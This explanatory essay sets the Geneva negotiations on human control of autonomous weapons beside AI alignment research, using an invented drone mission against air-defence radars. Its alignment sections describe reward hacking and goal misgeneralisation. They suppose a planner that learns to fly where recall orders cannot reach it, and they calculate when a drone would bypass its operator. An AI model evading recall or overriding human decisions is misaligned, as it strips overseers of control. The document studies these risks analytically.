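# Human control of autonomous weapons and AI alignment: why the two debates rarely meet

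## What the two debates are about

An autonomous weapon system can identify, select and attack targets without further human intervention once a person has activated it. Governments have discussed such weapons in Geneva since 2014, and much of the discussion has concerned human control, meaning what a person must know, decide and be able to stop when a machine uses force. Researchers in AI alignment, a largely civilian field, try to make AI systems do what their designers and users intend, and accept correction when they do not. The two subjects developed over roughly the same years, and people in both worry about machines that act on their own while somebody else answers for the result, but the two groups have had little to do with each other.

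### What makes a weapon autonomous

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), a humanitarian organisation that has helped shape much of the law of war, describes the mechanism in its *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026). Once the weapon is activated, its sensors measure things like heat, shape, speed or radio emissions. The weapon compares the readings with a "target profile", a general description such as the radar signature of a type of military vehicle, and strikes if they match. The person who launched the weapon therefore does not choose the particular object it hits, and probably will not know beforehand which one it will be, or exactly when and where the strike will happen.

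This definition doesn't require AI. A landmine meets it, and so do some guns that defend ships against incoming missiles. A missile that steers itself, or that locks on to a target a person has already picked, falls outside it. Militaries mostly use autonomous weapons against missiles, radars and warships, in places without civilians, and, except for mines, almost always with a supervisor who can intervene. The ICRC sees militaries becoming less strict about these practices.

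A remotely piloted drone differs from an autonomous weapon because its crew picks the target, however far they are from the aircraft, though news reports often confuse the two. *Killer Robots* (2013), a policy paper from the British campaign group Article 36, quotes the UK government on the Reaper, the armed drone that British forces flew over Afghanistan. By October 2012 they had fired 293 Hellfire missiles and dropped 52 laser-guided bombs from it, and every release required a command from the flight crew.

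Still, the gap between the two can be narrow. A 2011 British military doctrine note, which Article 36 also quotes, describes a hypothetical unmanned aircraft that searches an area for a type of target and reports what it finds to a supervisor. Letting the aircraft fire based on its own sensors would be "only a small technical step" from there.

Decision-support systems are a separate category. They propose or rank targets or actions and leave the formal decision to a person. According to the ICRC's *Submission to the United Nations Secretary-General on Artificial Intelligence*, they combine satellite images, sensor readings, social media and phone signals into analyses, recommendations and predictions. The weapon used in the strike may be an ordinary one. But people under pressure tend to accept a machine's output even when other evidence should make them doubt it, which is known as automation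 bias. The ICRC warns that a user who relies on the output alone becomes a "human rubber stamp". In that case the software has in effect chosen the target, even though a person made the formal decision.

Official definitions leave some hard cases unresolved. The Pentagon defines an autonomous weapon much as the ICRC does, and classifies a weapon as semi-autonomous if it can engage only individual targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* describes a case in which an operator sends a drone swarm against a tank formation spotted twenty minutes earlier, and the tanks have scattered by the time the swarm arrives. The Pentagon's wording does not settle whether the scattered tanks are still the group the operator selected. Whether a weapon is autonomous also depends partly on its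 engineering and partly on the rules its owners adopt. The Altius drones of the American company Anduril can carry out a whole mission with an operator only watching, but its chief executive said in 2023 that an operator still made the final call on each target.

### Three duties in the law of war

International humanitarian law (IHL), the law of armed conflict, governs the attack whatever the category. States agree on that much, as Le Poidevin reported for Reuters in *Progress on rules for lethal autonomous weapons urgently needed* (2026). The law places its duties on people and states, and a machine cannot owe any. Three of those duties matter most here.

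*Distinction* means attacking only combatants and military objectives, not civilians or civilian objects. The ICRC gives the example of a weapon set to strike utility trucks that soldiers have taken over, which may also strike similar trucks carrying civilians away from the fighting. A tank or a military radar poses less of a problem because it is a military object by nature, whereas a truck is one only while soldiers use it.

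*Proportionality* forbids an attack when the expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage. A commander may lawfully bomb a radar in an empty field but may have to spare an identical one beside a crowded hospital. The law gives no formula for weighing civilian deaths against military gains. Article 36 argues that deciding when the harm becomes excessive takes moral judgement, and that it is a mistake to treat this as a technical problem that better software will solve.

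The duty to take *precautions* requires an attacker to do everything feasible to spare civilians, including checking the target, choosing the weapon with care, and calling off the attack if the facts change. If a bus full of passengers pulls up beside the target and makes the attack disproportionate, an operator who can see the bus and still has time to stop the attack must do so. The ICRC infers that the law may require a commander to forgo a very fast autonomous weapon if it is feasible to use another weapon that would reduce harm to civilians by letting a person intervene before the strike.

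All of this calls for judgement about a particular place at a particular moment, but with an autonomous weapon the commander has to make that judgement at launch. On the ICRC's reading, the commander must be satisfied about every strike the weapon might make, whatever triggers it, across the whole area and for as long as the weapon stays active. Lawyers disagree about when an "attack" by such a weapon begins and whether several strikes count as one attack or many, so not all of them would describe the duty this way. Still, every reading seems to face the same difficulty. The longer the weapon runs and the larger the area it covers, the less the commander can know at launch about what it will meet.

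### Where the two fields came from

The phrase "meaningful human control" has dominated the weapons debate. In an April 2013 paper, the group Article 36 urged the British government to commit itself to such control over individual attacks. Ministers had already promised that weapons would always remain under human control. The group objected that this promise was empty, because someone always sets some of a mission's parameters, even for a fully autonomous weapon. It wanted operators to have adequate information about the target and its surroundings, to start each attack by a positive act, and to be accountable for the outcome.

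Later that year the parties to the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), which restricts particular kinds of arms, decided to call a meeting of experts. Informal meetings followed in 2014, 2015 and 2016, according to the *Timeline of LAWS in the CCW* from the UN's disarmament office, UNODA. ("LAWS" stands for lethal autonomous weapon systems.) In 2016 the parties set up a formal body, the Group of Governmental Experts (GGE), and UNODA dates its first meeting to November 2017. The convention's 128 parties decide by consensus, so a few states can block a decision, and Russia and the United States are among the states that think existing law is enough. In November 2026 the parties gave the GGE two more years to draft an international instrument and, according to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026), put off deciding whether it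 would be legally binding.

The alignment debate started from a different concern. In 1960 the mathematician Norbert Wiener warned that people had better be sure the purpose they put into a machine is the one they really want, and by the mid-2010s a research field had formed around that worry. Engineers build modern AI by choosing a training signal (a score, a set of labelled examples, people's ratings of the system's answers) rather than writing out its behaviour line by line. An algorithm then adjusts the system until it does well by that signal. The field's central problem arises because the signal only stands in for what the engineers want. In 2016 researchers at OpenAI described a program they had trained to play a boat-racing game, where points came from hitting targets along the course. The program found a lagoon where it could circle indefinitely, hitting the same few targets as they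 reappeared, and it scored better than human players without finishing the race.

A program can also learn the wrong goal when its score is well chosen. In a later experiment with another game, researchers rewarded a program for reaching a coin, which was exactly what they wanted it to do. During training, the coin always lay at the far right of the level. When they moved it, the program often ran past it to the right-hand end, because going right had worked just as well as getting the coin throughout training. Alignment researchers expect such mismatches to matter more as systems become more capable, so they also study corrigibility (a system's readiness to accept correction or shutdown) and scalable oversight (ways for people to supervise work they could not judge unaided).

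### Thirty minutes over an air-defence network

An invented example, the radar mission, shows how differently the two communities approach the same machine. An air force wants to open a gap in an enemy's air defences, so it sends a group of drones into a bounded area for thirty minutes to destroy air-defence radars. Each drone carries a recognition model, which is trained software that classifies whether an object detected by the sensors is such a radar. A planning model collects the sightings, ranks the targets and assigns drones to them. No person approves the individual strikes, though an operator can recall the drones while the radio link holds.

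Most of this already exists. Israel's Harpy drone, which homes in on radar emissions and destroys their source, dates from around 1990, and Just Security describes it as arguably autonomous under the Pentagon's definition. The V2U, a Russian drone from 2025 described by Ukrainian intelligence, can reportedly use AI to find, select and attack targets without an operator. The mission is also a fairly easy case legally. Military radars are military objects by nature. The ICRC also accepts that when a force uses autonomous weapons against radars as part of a larger attack on an air-defence system, the force may weigh the advantage of each strike in the context of the whole attack.

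The radar mission differs from the Harpy in using a recognition model. The Harpy follows a simple rule, homing in on radar emissions, and a crew can defeat it by switching the radar off. A trained model could still recognise the vehicle, but nobody wrote down the rule it uses. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues, 2025) warns that such models are brittle. Their performance can fall quickly outside the conditions they were trained in, sometimes because of changes that a person would think irrelevant. The paper gives the example of a targeting model trained in forests that misidentifies vehicles in a desert.

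A military lawyer or a delegate in Geneva would begin with the commander. Does she know enough about that area, over those thirty minutes, to say that anything likely to set off a strike would be a lawful target, at an acceptable cost to civilians? Perhaps a civilian airport inside the boundary has a radar of its own. If she cannot answer, she can shrink the area, shorten the flight, insist on a person's approval for each strike, or keep the drones on the ground. (With a person approving each entry on the ranked list, the planning model would be a decision-support system, and its code need not change at all.)

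An alignment researcher would first ask what the two models' training rewarded and what the models learned from it. If most of the training pictures showed radars on freshly cleared ground, the recognition model may have learned to detect cleared ground. If the planning model was scored in simulation by the number of radars destroyed before time ran out, it may have learned to favour easy and doubtful targets over the ones that matter. A recall order would also lower its score, so a sufficiently capable planner might learn to choose routes on which the radio link fails. This last possibility is speculative for such a narrow system, but it is the kind of problem alignment researchers worry about. The remedies are to improve the training signal, design tests that expose what the models have learned, and make sure that recall works.

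Either inquiry could end well and the mission could still go badly. The commander may have carefully set limits based on a target profile that the model does not in fact use. A perfectly aligned model would also faithfully carry out an unlawful order. And training a model to do what its designers intend is harder here than in a boat race, because a training algorithm needs some signal, and the ICRC holds that judgements about who and what may be attacked cannot be wholly reduced to numbers.

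Both debates are about how people stay in charge of machines that act on their own, yet the two communities have surprisingly rarely discussed the question together. The ICRC wants a ban on autonomous weapons whose effects a user cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain, and those three aims would make up most of a research programme in alignment. But Simmons-Edler and colleagues describe AI researchers as largely isolated from discussions of military governance, with defence officials leading the early efforts at regulation and scientists contributing little. They argue for bringing AI researchers in, and they write about AI researchers in general, so their paper is only indirect evidence about alignment. The difference in vocabulary supports their account. Delegates to the weapons talks speak of judgement, responsibility and lawful use, and reason from treaties, military practice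 and earlier weapons bans, in meetings where every state must agree. Alignment researchers speak of objectives, generalisation and oversight, and publish experiments on models, many of them from the companies that build those models.

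## How the weapons talks in Geneva define human control

From 2024 to 2026 the GGE worked on a single draft, which delegates called the rolling text. The group's chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, revised it as the talks went on. The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), the version of 18 December 2025, uses the phrase "context-appropriate human judgement and control" and lists measures for achieving it. It does not contain the phrase "meaningful human control". The governments adopted a final report by consensus on 5 September 2026, after American and Russian diplomats had struck out several of the provisions that spelled out what the draft's phrase meant.

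### From "meaningful" to "context-appropriate"

Critics had asked for years what "meaningful" meant, and two early papers tried to define it. One of them, *Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems* (2015) by Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre, proposed three components. First, the operator makes an informed, conscious decision to use the weapon. Second, the operator knows enough about the target, the weapon and the surroundings to judge that the attack is lawful. Third, engineers have designed and tested the weapon, and the military has trained its operators, well enough for human control to work in practice. Horowitz and Scharre also warned against a standard so strict that weapons in ordinary use for decades would fail it. The crew of a Second World War bomber, for instance, had only a rough idea where any one of its unguided bombs would land.

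Heather Roff and Richard Moyes wrote *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Autonomous Weapons* (2016) for one of the informal meetings in Geneva. They began with two arrangements that they expected nearly everyone to reject. In one, a machine uses force with no human control at all. In the other, a person presses the fire button whenever a computer prompts, without understanding what is going on. Control worth the name, they argued, needs predictable, reliable and transparent technology, accurate information for the user, a person who acts in time and can still step in, and someone who answers for the outcome. The two papers overlap a good deal, but Roff and Moyes put properties of the machine itself at the top of their list. Those are the properties that delegates dropped from the text ten years later. (Philosophers have since offered a stricter account, on which a system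 must track human reasons and its actions must trace back to a person who understands it.)

Neither paper gives a threshold for how much the operator must know or how late she may still step in. The lawyer Rebecca Crootof pointed out in 2016 that meaningful human control was immensely popular although its supporters had not agreed on what it required. The vagueness was useful, as its defenders usually reply, because it let governments that wanted a ban and governments that wanted no new law discuss the same question. The law of war also already relies on vague words like "feasible" and "excessive". But the rule against excessive harm binds states, and military lawyers and courts have had decades to work out what it means in manuals and rulings. A vague phrase in a non-binding text lacks that legal force and has much less interpretation to clarify it.

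Defining control more exactly creates other problems. Amoroso and Tamburrini (2019) criticised the Dutch position of the time for leaving a weapon's autonomy unrestrained after launch, which they found deeply problematic where civilians are present. They also doubted that one protocol could suit every weapon, since a gun that shoots down incoming rockets may need less strict control than a weapon that searches for targets in a town. The term "context-appropriate" allows for such differences, but it also suits governments that want to decide for themselves what their own context requires.

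The word "judgement" in the phrase reflects an American preference. The United States has long spoken of "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, and it argued in a 2018 working paper that control and judgement can exist without each other. An operator who only approves whatever strike the machine recommends might control every function of the weapon and still exercise hardly any judgement. The December text includes both the American term and the campaigners' term, "control".

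The 2019 report of the Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) did not refer to human control, as the disarmament group Reaching Critical Will noted in *CCW Report, Vol. 7, No. 7*. By 2023 the GGE had agreed that states should limit the types of targets and the duration and scope of operations, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems adopts 2023 report* (2023).

### Five measures and a purpose

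The December text comes closest to defining human control where it states that human judgement and control "is needed to ensure" that the use and effects of these weapons comply with international law, particularly IHL. This gives the purpose of control but leaves open how much is required. The text then lists five measures, and the radar mission is a fair test of them.

First, a responsible chain of command operates the weapon, and a human assesses the legal obligations, with "due regard for ethical considerations". In the radar mission, the commander makes this assessment before launch.

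Second, the people responsible can adequately anticipate and control the weapon's effects. They do this partly by limiting the types of targets, the duration, the area and the number of attacks. The radar mission is already limited to one type of target, thirty minutes and an area marked on the map. The air force might also cap the number of strikes.

The third measure is that the system must not be able to change its mission parameters significantly without human intervention, including by learning during the mission. The planning model could not extend the boundary to reach a promising radar two kilometres outside it, and the recognition model could not change during the flight what it classifies as a radar.

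The fourth measure is that someone can deactivate the weapon in time "and/or" the weapon can destroy, deactivate or neutralise itself. Because of the "and/or", a force could satisfy this measure with only a timer, even if the enemy jammed the radio link and no one could recall the weapon. Nothing here covers alignment researchers' worry that a planner could learn to fly where the recall order cannot reach it.

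The fifth measure limits the weapon to a defined perimeter and to "military objects".

Most of these measures limit where and when the weapon can operate. A commander can set those limits without knowing how the recognition model tells a radar from a lorry, which is an advantage when the model is hard to understand. But the limits control only where and when mistakes happen. If there is a civilian airport inside the boundary, the recognition model still has to identify targets correctly.

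States may not use such a weapon if they cannot anticipate its effects in an attack and limit them as IHL requires. This prohibition underlies the measures, but the measures themselves use only the word "should". According to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 1*, the chair moved the phrase on human control from the part that restates existing law to the part on obligations specific to these weapons. That made control look more like a new duty, which some governments did not want.

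Other provisions cover the time before and after a mission. States should review the legality of a new weapon, and review it again after changes that significantly affect how it finds and attacks targets. A second review could well be needed if the air force retrained its recognition model between missions. States should also test the weapon, including in realistic simulations, train the people who use it, and take steps against biased data and automation bias. The wording on accountability is firmer. Responsibility "cannot be transferred to machines", and states must have ways to investigate incidents that may have broken the law. If a drone hit the airport's radar, the air force could not satisfy these provisions by blaming the model, though it might still struggle to find out why the model made its mistake.

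### Which weapons count

The rules on control apply only to weapons that fit the text's definition of an autonomous weapon, so delegates argued over its wording. The December version defines such a weapon much as the ICRC does, by what it "can" do without an operator stepping in. A weapon still counts if a person set the target parameters beforehand or if a particular use kills nobody. The chair's June 2026 version, as quoted in the Lieber Institute's *Target Selection by Machines* (2026), also used "can". By September the wording had become "is capable of".

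On the afternoon of 4 September the chair put his understanding of those words on record, according to an automatic, unofficial United Nations transcript. He took them to refer to what a system is capable of doing, regardless of what it was designed for or mainly does. The group had considered wording based on purpose and had not adopted it. An air force therefore could not exclude its radar hunters from the category by calling them reconnaissance aircraft with a secondary strike mode.

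The United States had argued for a different approach, in which a weapon's category depends on how it is used as well as on the machine itself. The US paper *Agenda item 5(b)* (2020) gives the example of a missile that can recognise and attack tanks by itself. The missile is semi-autonomous if an operator identifies a particular tank and fires, but autonomous if the operator sends it to loiter over an area and find tanks.

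An exception in the September text restores much of that view. A weapon falls outside the description when people have chosen a specific target or a "specific group of targets". The chair explained that such a group must be one the attackers have determined themselves, such as a particular formation. A class of targets from which the machine picks does not qualify. So the exception seems to apply if planners choose three radars from that morning's satellite pictures and send the drones to those three, but it does not apply if they send the drones to find any radar of a given type.

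But many air-defence radars move. Ireland raised this problem earlier that week, according to the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), another of the automatic transcripts. The longer a system operates and the farther it travels, the less reliable the operator's original assessment becomes. Ireland called the exception a loophole and backed a Brazilian amendment to tie it to the time and circumstances of the attack. Bangladesh wanted to change the word order to "a group of specific targets", so that a person would have to determine each target, not just the group. The chair's recorded understanding keeps the original word order and mentions neither time nor distance, so it would not settle the case of the tank formation that scatters in the twenty minutes before the drones arrive.

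The central phrase changed as well. On the last afternoon Turkey referred to it as "control and human judgment", and the chair later summarised the report in much the same words. "Human" can cover both nouns in the December version, but grammatically it covers only "judgment" in the new one. This might allow a state to argue that an automatic safeguard counts as control, though that may be reading too much into the word order. Human Rights Watch's *UN talks on killer robots ends with calls for negotiations growing* (2026) describes the report as affirming "human control and judgment", in which "human" can still cover both nouns.

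### What came out on the last day

The draft was already a compromise by the last Thursday of the session. The chair had just removed a paragraph on manufacturing and transferring weapons that cannot be used lawfully. He explained that some delegations rejected "shall" because it sounded like a treaty, while "should" might weaken duties states already had. According to the United Nations transcript of that day, Switzerland called the remaining text a minimum basis and warned that further cuts could endanger the whole package. Brazil said further dilution was untenable.

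*The Washington Post* reconstructed the final day of the talks from documents and three people familiar with them, and IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards* (2026) summarises its account. American and Russian diplomats spent nearly fifteen hours revising the text, with the UN's cameras off and civil-society observers out of the room. They removed the requirement that the weapons work in a "predictable" and "reliable" manner, the reference to ethical considerations, and a provision for humans to review targets identified by AI before an attack. Human Rights Watch's list of deletions confirms the first two and adds references to explainability, traceability, and design and development. It does not mention the review of targets, so the newspaper's sources are the only evidence for that deletion.

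The words "predictable and reliable" were in the July 2026 draft but are not in the December text. The ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) describes a requirement in the draft that the functions for identifying, selecting and engaging targets be adequately predictable and reliable. For the radar mission, this requirement would have applied to the recognition model itself. The air force would have needed evidence that the model detects radars rather than freshly cleared ground, and that it still does so in a desert if its training pictures came from a forest. According to the chair's account of the final report, the commander must still be able to understand the anticipated effects in different circumstances. She might manage that by keeping the area small enough and the flight short enough, even if nobody understands the model well.

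The two sides disagreed about what these words add to the law. The ICRC considers that they put into practice the existing ban on indiscriminate attacks. The chair acknowledged on the Thursday that some delegations objected to terms in this part of the draft because IHL does not use them and states do not share an interpretation of them. The second objection has some merit, since "reliable" could mean right 90% of the time or 99.9%. Engineers would resolve this by specifying a test and a pass mark, whereas the delegates removed the word.

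*Explainable and traceable.* After a strike on the airport's radar, investigators would want to know what the sensors recorded, what output the model produced from it, and who had approved which version of the software. The duty to investigate exists with or without these two words, but the results of an investigation may depend on them, because nobody can recover data that the drone never recorded.

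*Ethical considerations.* "Due regard" was never a strong duty, and this deletion would probably change little about the radar mission. It matters more to the case for human control, which the text justifies as a means of complying with the law. If a future weapon complied better than soldiers do, that justification would weaken, and anyone who still wanted a person to decide would need a different reason. The usual one is that a machine should not decide to kill a human being even when the killing is lawful. The reference to ethics left room for that argument.

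The provision on human review of targets could have transformed the mission, depending on how one reads it. If a person had to review each radar the drones found before they attacked it, the planning model would become a decision-support system. If a person only had to review the target type and the likely effects before launch, the commander already meets the requirement. The nearest passage in the December text, on a human assessing legal obligations, fits this weaker reading. The legal duty to verify targets remains, but the delegates removed an agreed statement that a human has to do the reviewing.

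*Design and development.* The December text required states to take its prohibitions and measures into account in the "design, development, and use" of the weapons. An alignment researcher would look at development first, because that is when developers set the planner's scoring rule, and a bad rule may cause harm long before a commander draws a boundary. The report still includes legal reviews and some life-cycle measures, so it continues to cover this stage in part.

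Human Rights Watch also objects that the text now covers only international humanitarian law, not international law in general. The narrower scope hardly affects an attack on a military radar in wartime, but it would matter if a police force bought the same technology, because human rights law allows force only as a last resort.

These deletions changed the starting point for any treaty, but not anyone's legal duties, since the report is non-binding and IHL applies as before. The report largely keeps the draft's outer limits on a mission but drops much of what the draft had required of the machine.

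### Who wanted what

The ICRC wanted to keep the whole July draft and add two rules. The first would ban autonomous weapons that are triggered by the presence of people or whose target profile represents people. The ICRC finds it hard to imagine realistic combat in which such a weapon would not risk unlawful killings, including of soldiers who are wounded or trying to surrender. The second would limit autonomous weapons to targets that are military objectives by nature, a restriction that earlier drafts had contained in some form. Both rules would allow the radar mission, even though the radar's crew might die, but the second would forbid a mission against lorries carrying ammunition.

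Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of campaign groups, links control to accountability. Its *Statement on Box V* (2026) argues that nobody can be properly responsible for a weapon without meaningful human control over it, and that a working understanding of the system is a key part of that control. The campaign wanted a binding treaty. In *Box IV* (2026), it asked delegates to delete the words "in addition to their legal obligations" from the passage on reviews and testing. Those words present the measures as extras, and the campaign wanted them to become obligations. Its director, Nicole van Rooijen, told Reuters that states had "substantially diluted" three years of work in the last hours of the talks (Asharq Al-Awsat, *States Reach Agreement at Autonomous Weapons Talks in Geneva*, 2026).

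Austria has been among the governments pressing hardest for a treaty. At a preparatory meeting the following week, recorded in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, its delegate insisted that humans must always remain in control and complained that a few delegations had brought fundamental changes "at last minute". Austria still joined the consensus and wanted the thinner text to serve as the basis for negotiations. It argued that more discussion without a mandate to negotiate would resolve nothing.

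The United States favours national guidelines over binding international rules, and during the talks it sought flexibility on human judgement. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) notes that US policy does not prohibit autonomous weapons. The Pentagon's directive requires appropriate levels of human judgement and sets up a review procedure. The American objection to "reliable" seems inconsistent with an earlier submission, in which the United States said that what mattered most was that people "can rely on" these weapons to select and engage targets. *美俄被曝在联合国管控AI武器谈判中弱化安全条款* (Tan, 2026) also relays the Post's finding that several provisions of the 2023 directive resemble what the diplomats deleted in Geneva. Perhaps Washington objects less to the requirements than to other governments holding it to them. But President Trump ordered a revision of the directive in June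 2026, and the Pentagon had not released the new version by late September, so the domestic requirements may not last either.

At the same preparatory meeting, Russia's delegate called human control an important element in complying with IHL and argued that states should choose its forms and methods for themselves. Taken literally, this would let each government decide what human control means and whether it has exercised it. Russia also sees no convincing case for new restrictions and expects autonomous weapons to reduce the harm of war.

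Turkey accepted the report with reservations. In its view, the references to control and human judgement create no new legal standard and do not require constant direct control in every phase of a weapon's use. Turkey holds that a weapon may act on its own within parameters that a person has authorised, including to navigate and to protect itself. That seems a natural reading of the text, and few supporters of regulation ask for constant control. But the wording is broad enough that Turkey could join the consensus while maintaining that the group's work should not become the basis of a binding instrument, and Austria could join in the hope that it would.

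### Two more years

By early September, Human Rights Watch counted 76 states in favour of negotiating binding rules, including 70 parties to the convention, a majority of its members. Halfway through the Review Conference in November, the number supporting a binding instrument had risen to 98, according to Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. On 18 November, the ICRC again called on governments to preserve "meaningful human control" (*Autonomous weapons*, 2026).

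Starting negotiations requires consensus rather than a majority, so American and Russian opposition was enough to prevent them. Ziegler (2026), in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*, reports that diplomats could not agree on a mandate to negotiate a binding ban. On 20 November they agreed that the GGE would continue drafting until 2028. The Japanese outlet 日本時事新聞, in *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (2026), adds that the conference left it to the GGE to recommend whether the text should be legally binding. The GGE also decides by consensus, so Russia and the United States can each block that recommendation.

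## How alignment research defines control

Alignment researchers have no agreed text like the one in Geneva. They have a set of technical problems. In the alignment sense, people would control a system if researchers could solve all of these problems for it. Most of the problems concern what the system has learned in training, which the September report covered in the least detail.

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, a research agenda by Casper, Mindermann, Galeev and more than a hundred contributors, treats defining a system's purpose, building the system, and verifying that it works as specified as separate tasks. It gives control after deployment its own chapter. Other researchers divide the field differently, but nearly all ask whether the goal is right, whether training has instilled it, whether the system still pursues it in new situations, whether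 the system accepts correction, and whether people can still judge its work.

### Getting the goal into the machine

Engineers must first turn what they want into a score. Suppose they give the planning model in the radar mission one point for each radar destroyed and take away two for each strike on anything else. Any strike with a better than two-in-three chance of hitting a radar then raises the model's score on average. The engineers have therefore accepted up to a one-in-three chance of hitting something else, perhaps without noticing. They can raise the penalty, but any figure still fixes how many destroyed radars make up for one wrong strike, and an empty lorry and a school would need very different figures.

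A sensible score still leaves open what the model learns from it. When conditions change, a model that learned the wrong thing may simply stop working, which is bad but fairly easy to notice. Or it may keep all its skill and use it to reach the wrong place, as the coin program did. A planner that failed like that would fly well, coordinate well and attack the wrong things. (Capable models may also behave differently when they detect a test, which makes such failures harder to find beforehand.)

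Training often relies on people's ratings, which are only as good as the raters' judgment. A reviewer can probably check a list of ten proposed targets, but she can't easily check a plan that sends forty drones through overlapping radar coverage at staggered times. *Scalable oversight* usually means having other AI systems help her. In *debate*, which Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed in 2018, two models argue for opposing answers and a person picks the winner. They hoped that exposing a false claim would be easier than defending one. In their small demonstration, the judge was a simple image classifier that saw only six pixels of a handwritten digit. Its accuracy rose from 59% to 89% when two debaters chose the pixels.

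*AI-assisted critique* is simpler. One model lists faults in another's work, and a person checks whether they are real. A critic might point out that one drone's route crosses a hospital's grounds, which the reviewer can confirm on a map without understanding the rest of the plan. But the critic may miss the same faults as the planning model, and experiments on human reviewers have had mixed results. The Singapore agenda also warns that developers increasingly use AI to oversee AI, so people may struggle to verify the oversight. Nobody has time for a debate over each strike in a thirty-minute mission, so these methods would mostly be used earlier, when engineers score simulated missions or planners review the route.

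### The off-switch game

Because these methods can fail, researchers also want machines to be corrigible. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) lists four requirements that Nate Soares and colleagues set out in 2015. A corrigible planner would tolerate or assist a recall. It would not mislead its operators, such as by reporting doubtful sightings as firm ones. It would tend to repair broken safety measures, such as a failed radio link. It would also preserve people's ability to correct it as it changes, so that a retrained version still returns when recalled. The Geneva measure on deactivation covers roughly the first requirement.

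Alignment researchers worry that a machine might resist being switched off even if it has no survival instinct. The computer scientist Stuart Russell summarizes the reason as "You can't fetch the coffee if you're dead." A machine can't finish its task once it is switched off, so almost any goal gives it some reason to stay on.

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan, Russell and colleagues, 2016) examines when a machine would have a reason to leave its off switch alone. In the game, a robot can carry out an action at once, switch itself off, or announce the action and wait for a human to allow it or switch the robot off. The robot's purpose is to do what is good for the human, but it is unsure how good the action is, and switching off has a value of zero.

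Take a drone that has found what looks like a radar. It puts the chance of a good strike, worth +10, at 0.9, and the chance of a bad one, worth −20, at 0.1. (The numbers are invented, and the law of war has no such scale.) Acting alone is then worth

0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 20 = 7.

If the drone waits for an operator who never errs, she approves the good strikes and stops the bad ones, which is worth

0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 0 = 9.

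The drone does better by asking, even though nobody has ordered it to, because the human's decision gives it information it lacks. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove more generally that if the human is perfectly rational, waiting for her decision is never worse than the alternatives, and is strictly better whenever the robot's estimate allows for both a good and a bad outcome.

Real operators make mistakes and run out of time. Suppose she blocks or misses 20% of the good strikes and stops 90% of the bad ones. Waiting is now worth

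0.9 × 0.8 × 10 − 0.1 × 0.1 × 20 = 7.2 − 0.2 = 7,

the same as acting alone, so the human adds nothing. If she lost 30% of the good strikes, waiting would be worth only 6.1, and a drone built to serve her interests would do better, by its own reckoning, to bypass her. The paper's example is a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which probably shouldn't offer its passenger a big red button.

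The same thing happens if the machine is too sure of itself. Suppose the operator still loses 20% of good strikes, but the drone estimates the chance of a good strike at 0.99. By its estimate, acting alone is now worth 9.7 and asking is worth 7.9, though nothing about the target or the operator has changed. Designers can make the machine less certain, but beyond a point this makes it less useful, and the loss grows when it has more actions to choose from.

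The result helps explain the danger of machines that put their own judgment above a human's, but it fits a chain of command poorly. A commander has the authority to call off an attack even if the weapon is right more often than she is. The game also assumes a machine that is already trying to serve the human, and *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) describes building one as a difficult open problem. A planner scored on radars destroyed isn't trying to serve the human, because its score always treats destroying more radars as better.

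### When the link is jammed

Suppose the air force changes the mission so that the drone must ask before each strike and hold fire if it gets no answer. With a perfect operator and a link that always works, asking is worth 9. If the link works only 70% of the time, asking is worth 6.3, less than acting alone. When the link works less than about 78% of the time, a drone that is sincerely trying to help has a reason to stop asking.

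Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use the example of lightning to explain why it matters what switches a robot off. A human's decision to switch the robot off is evidence that its action was bad, whereas the robot learns nothing from a lightning strike and only loses the chance to act. A jammed link resembles the lightning but may be worse, because an enemy jams to protect its radars, and a well-informed planner might even take the loss of contact as a sign that it has come to the right place.

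The air force could instead treat silence as permission to act. The drone would then lose nothing by asking, since it gets the operator's judgement when the link works and acts on its own when the link fails. But an enemy could then remove the human from the decision by jamming the link. Devitt (2021), in *Normative Epistemology for Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems*, uses the theory of knowledge to reach a more cautious answer. A drone that normally confirms a target through its own classifier, an operator and outside intelligence may no longer have enough justification to strike when it has only the classifier, and may have to withdraw. That seems closer to legal expectations. It also means designers should fix the rule for a lost link outside the planner's calculation, and check that the planner cannot steer towards places where the link is lost.

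The models described so far assume that the human knows everything relevant to the decision. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) drops that assumption. In one example, a person wants an assistant to delete some files. Only she knows whether her computer runs an old or a new operating system, and only the assistant knows which system the deletion code was written for. Running old code on the new system is a nuisance, while running new code on the old system crashes the computer. The average payoff is 1 if the assistant always asks before running the code. It rises to 1.75 if the assistant asks only when the code is new, even though the person is perfectly rational.

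A drone and its operator are in a similar position. The drone's sensors may show a vehicle the operator can't see, while she may know about an airport that is missing from its map. Garber and colleagues prove that if either side knows everything the other knows, that side can make the decision alone, but here neither does. More communication never lowers the best achievable payoff, but a limited channel can make the machine defer less often.

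### What current models do when told to stop

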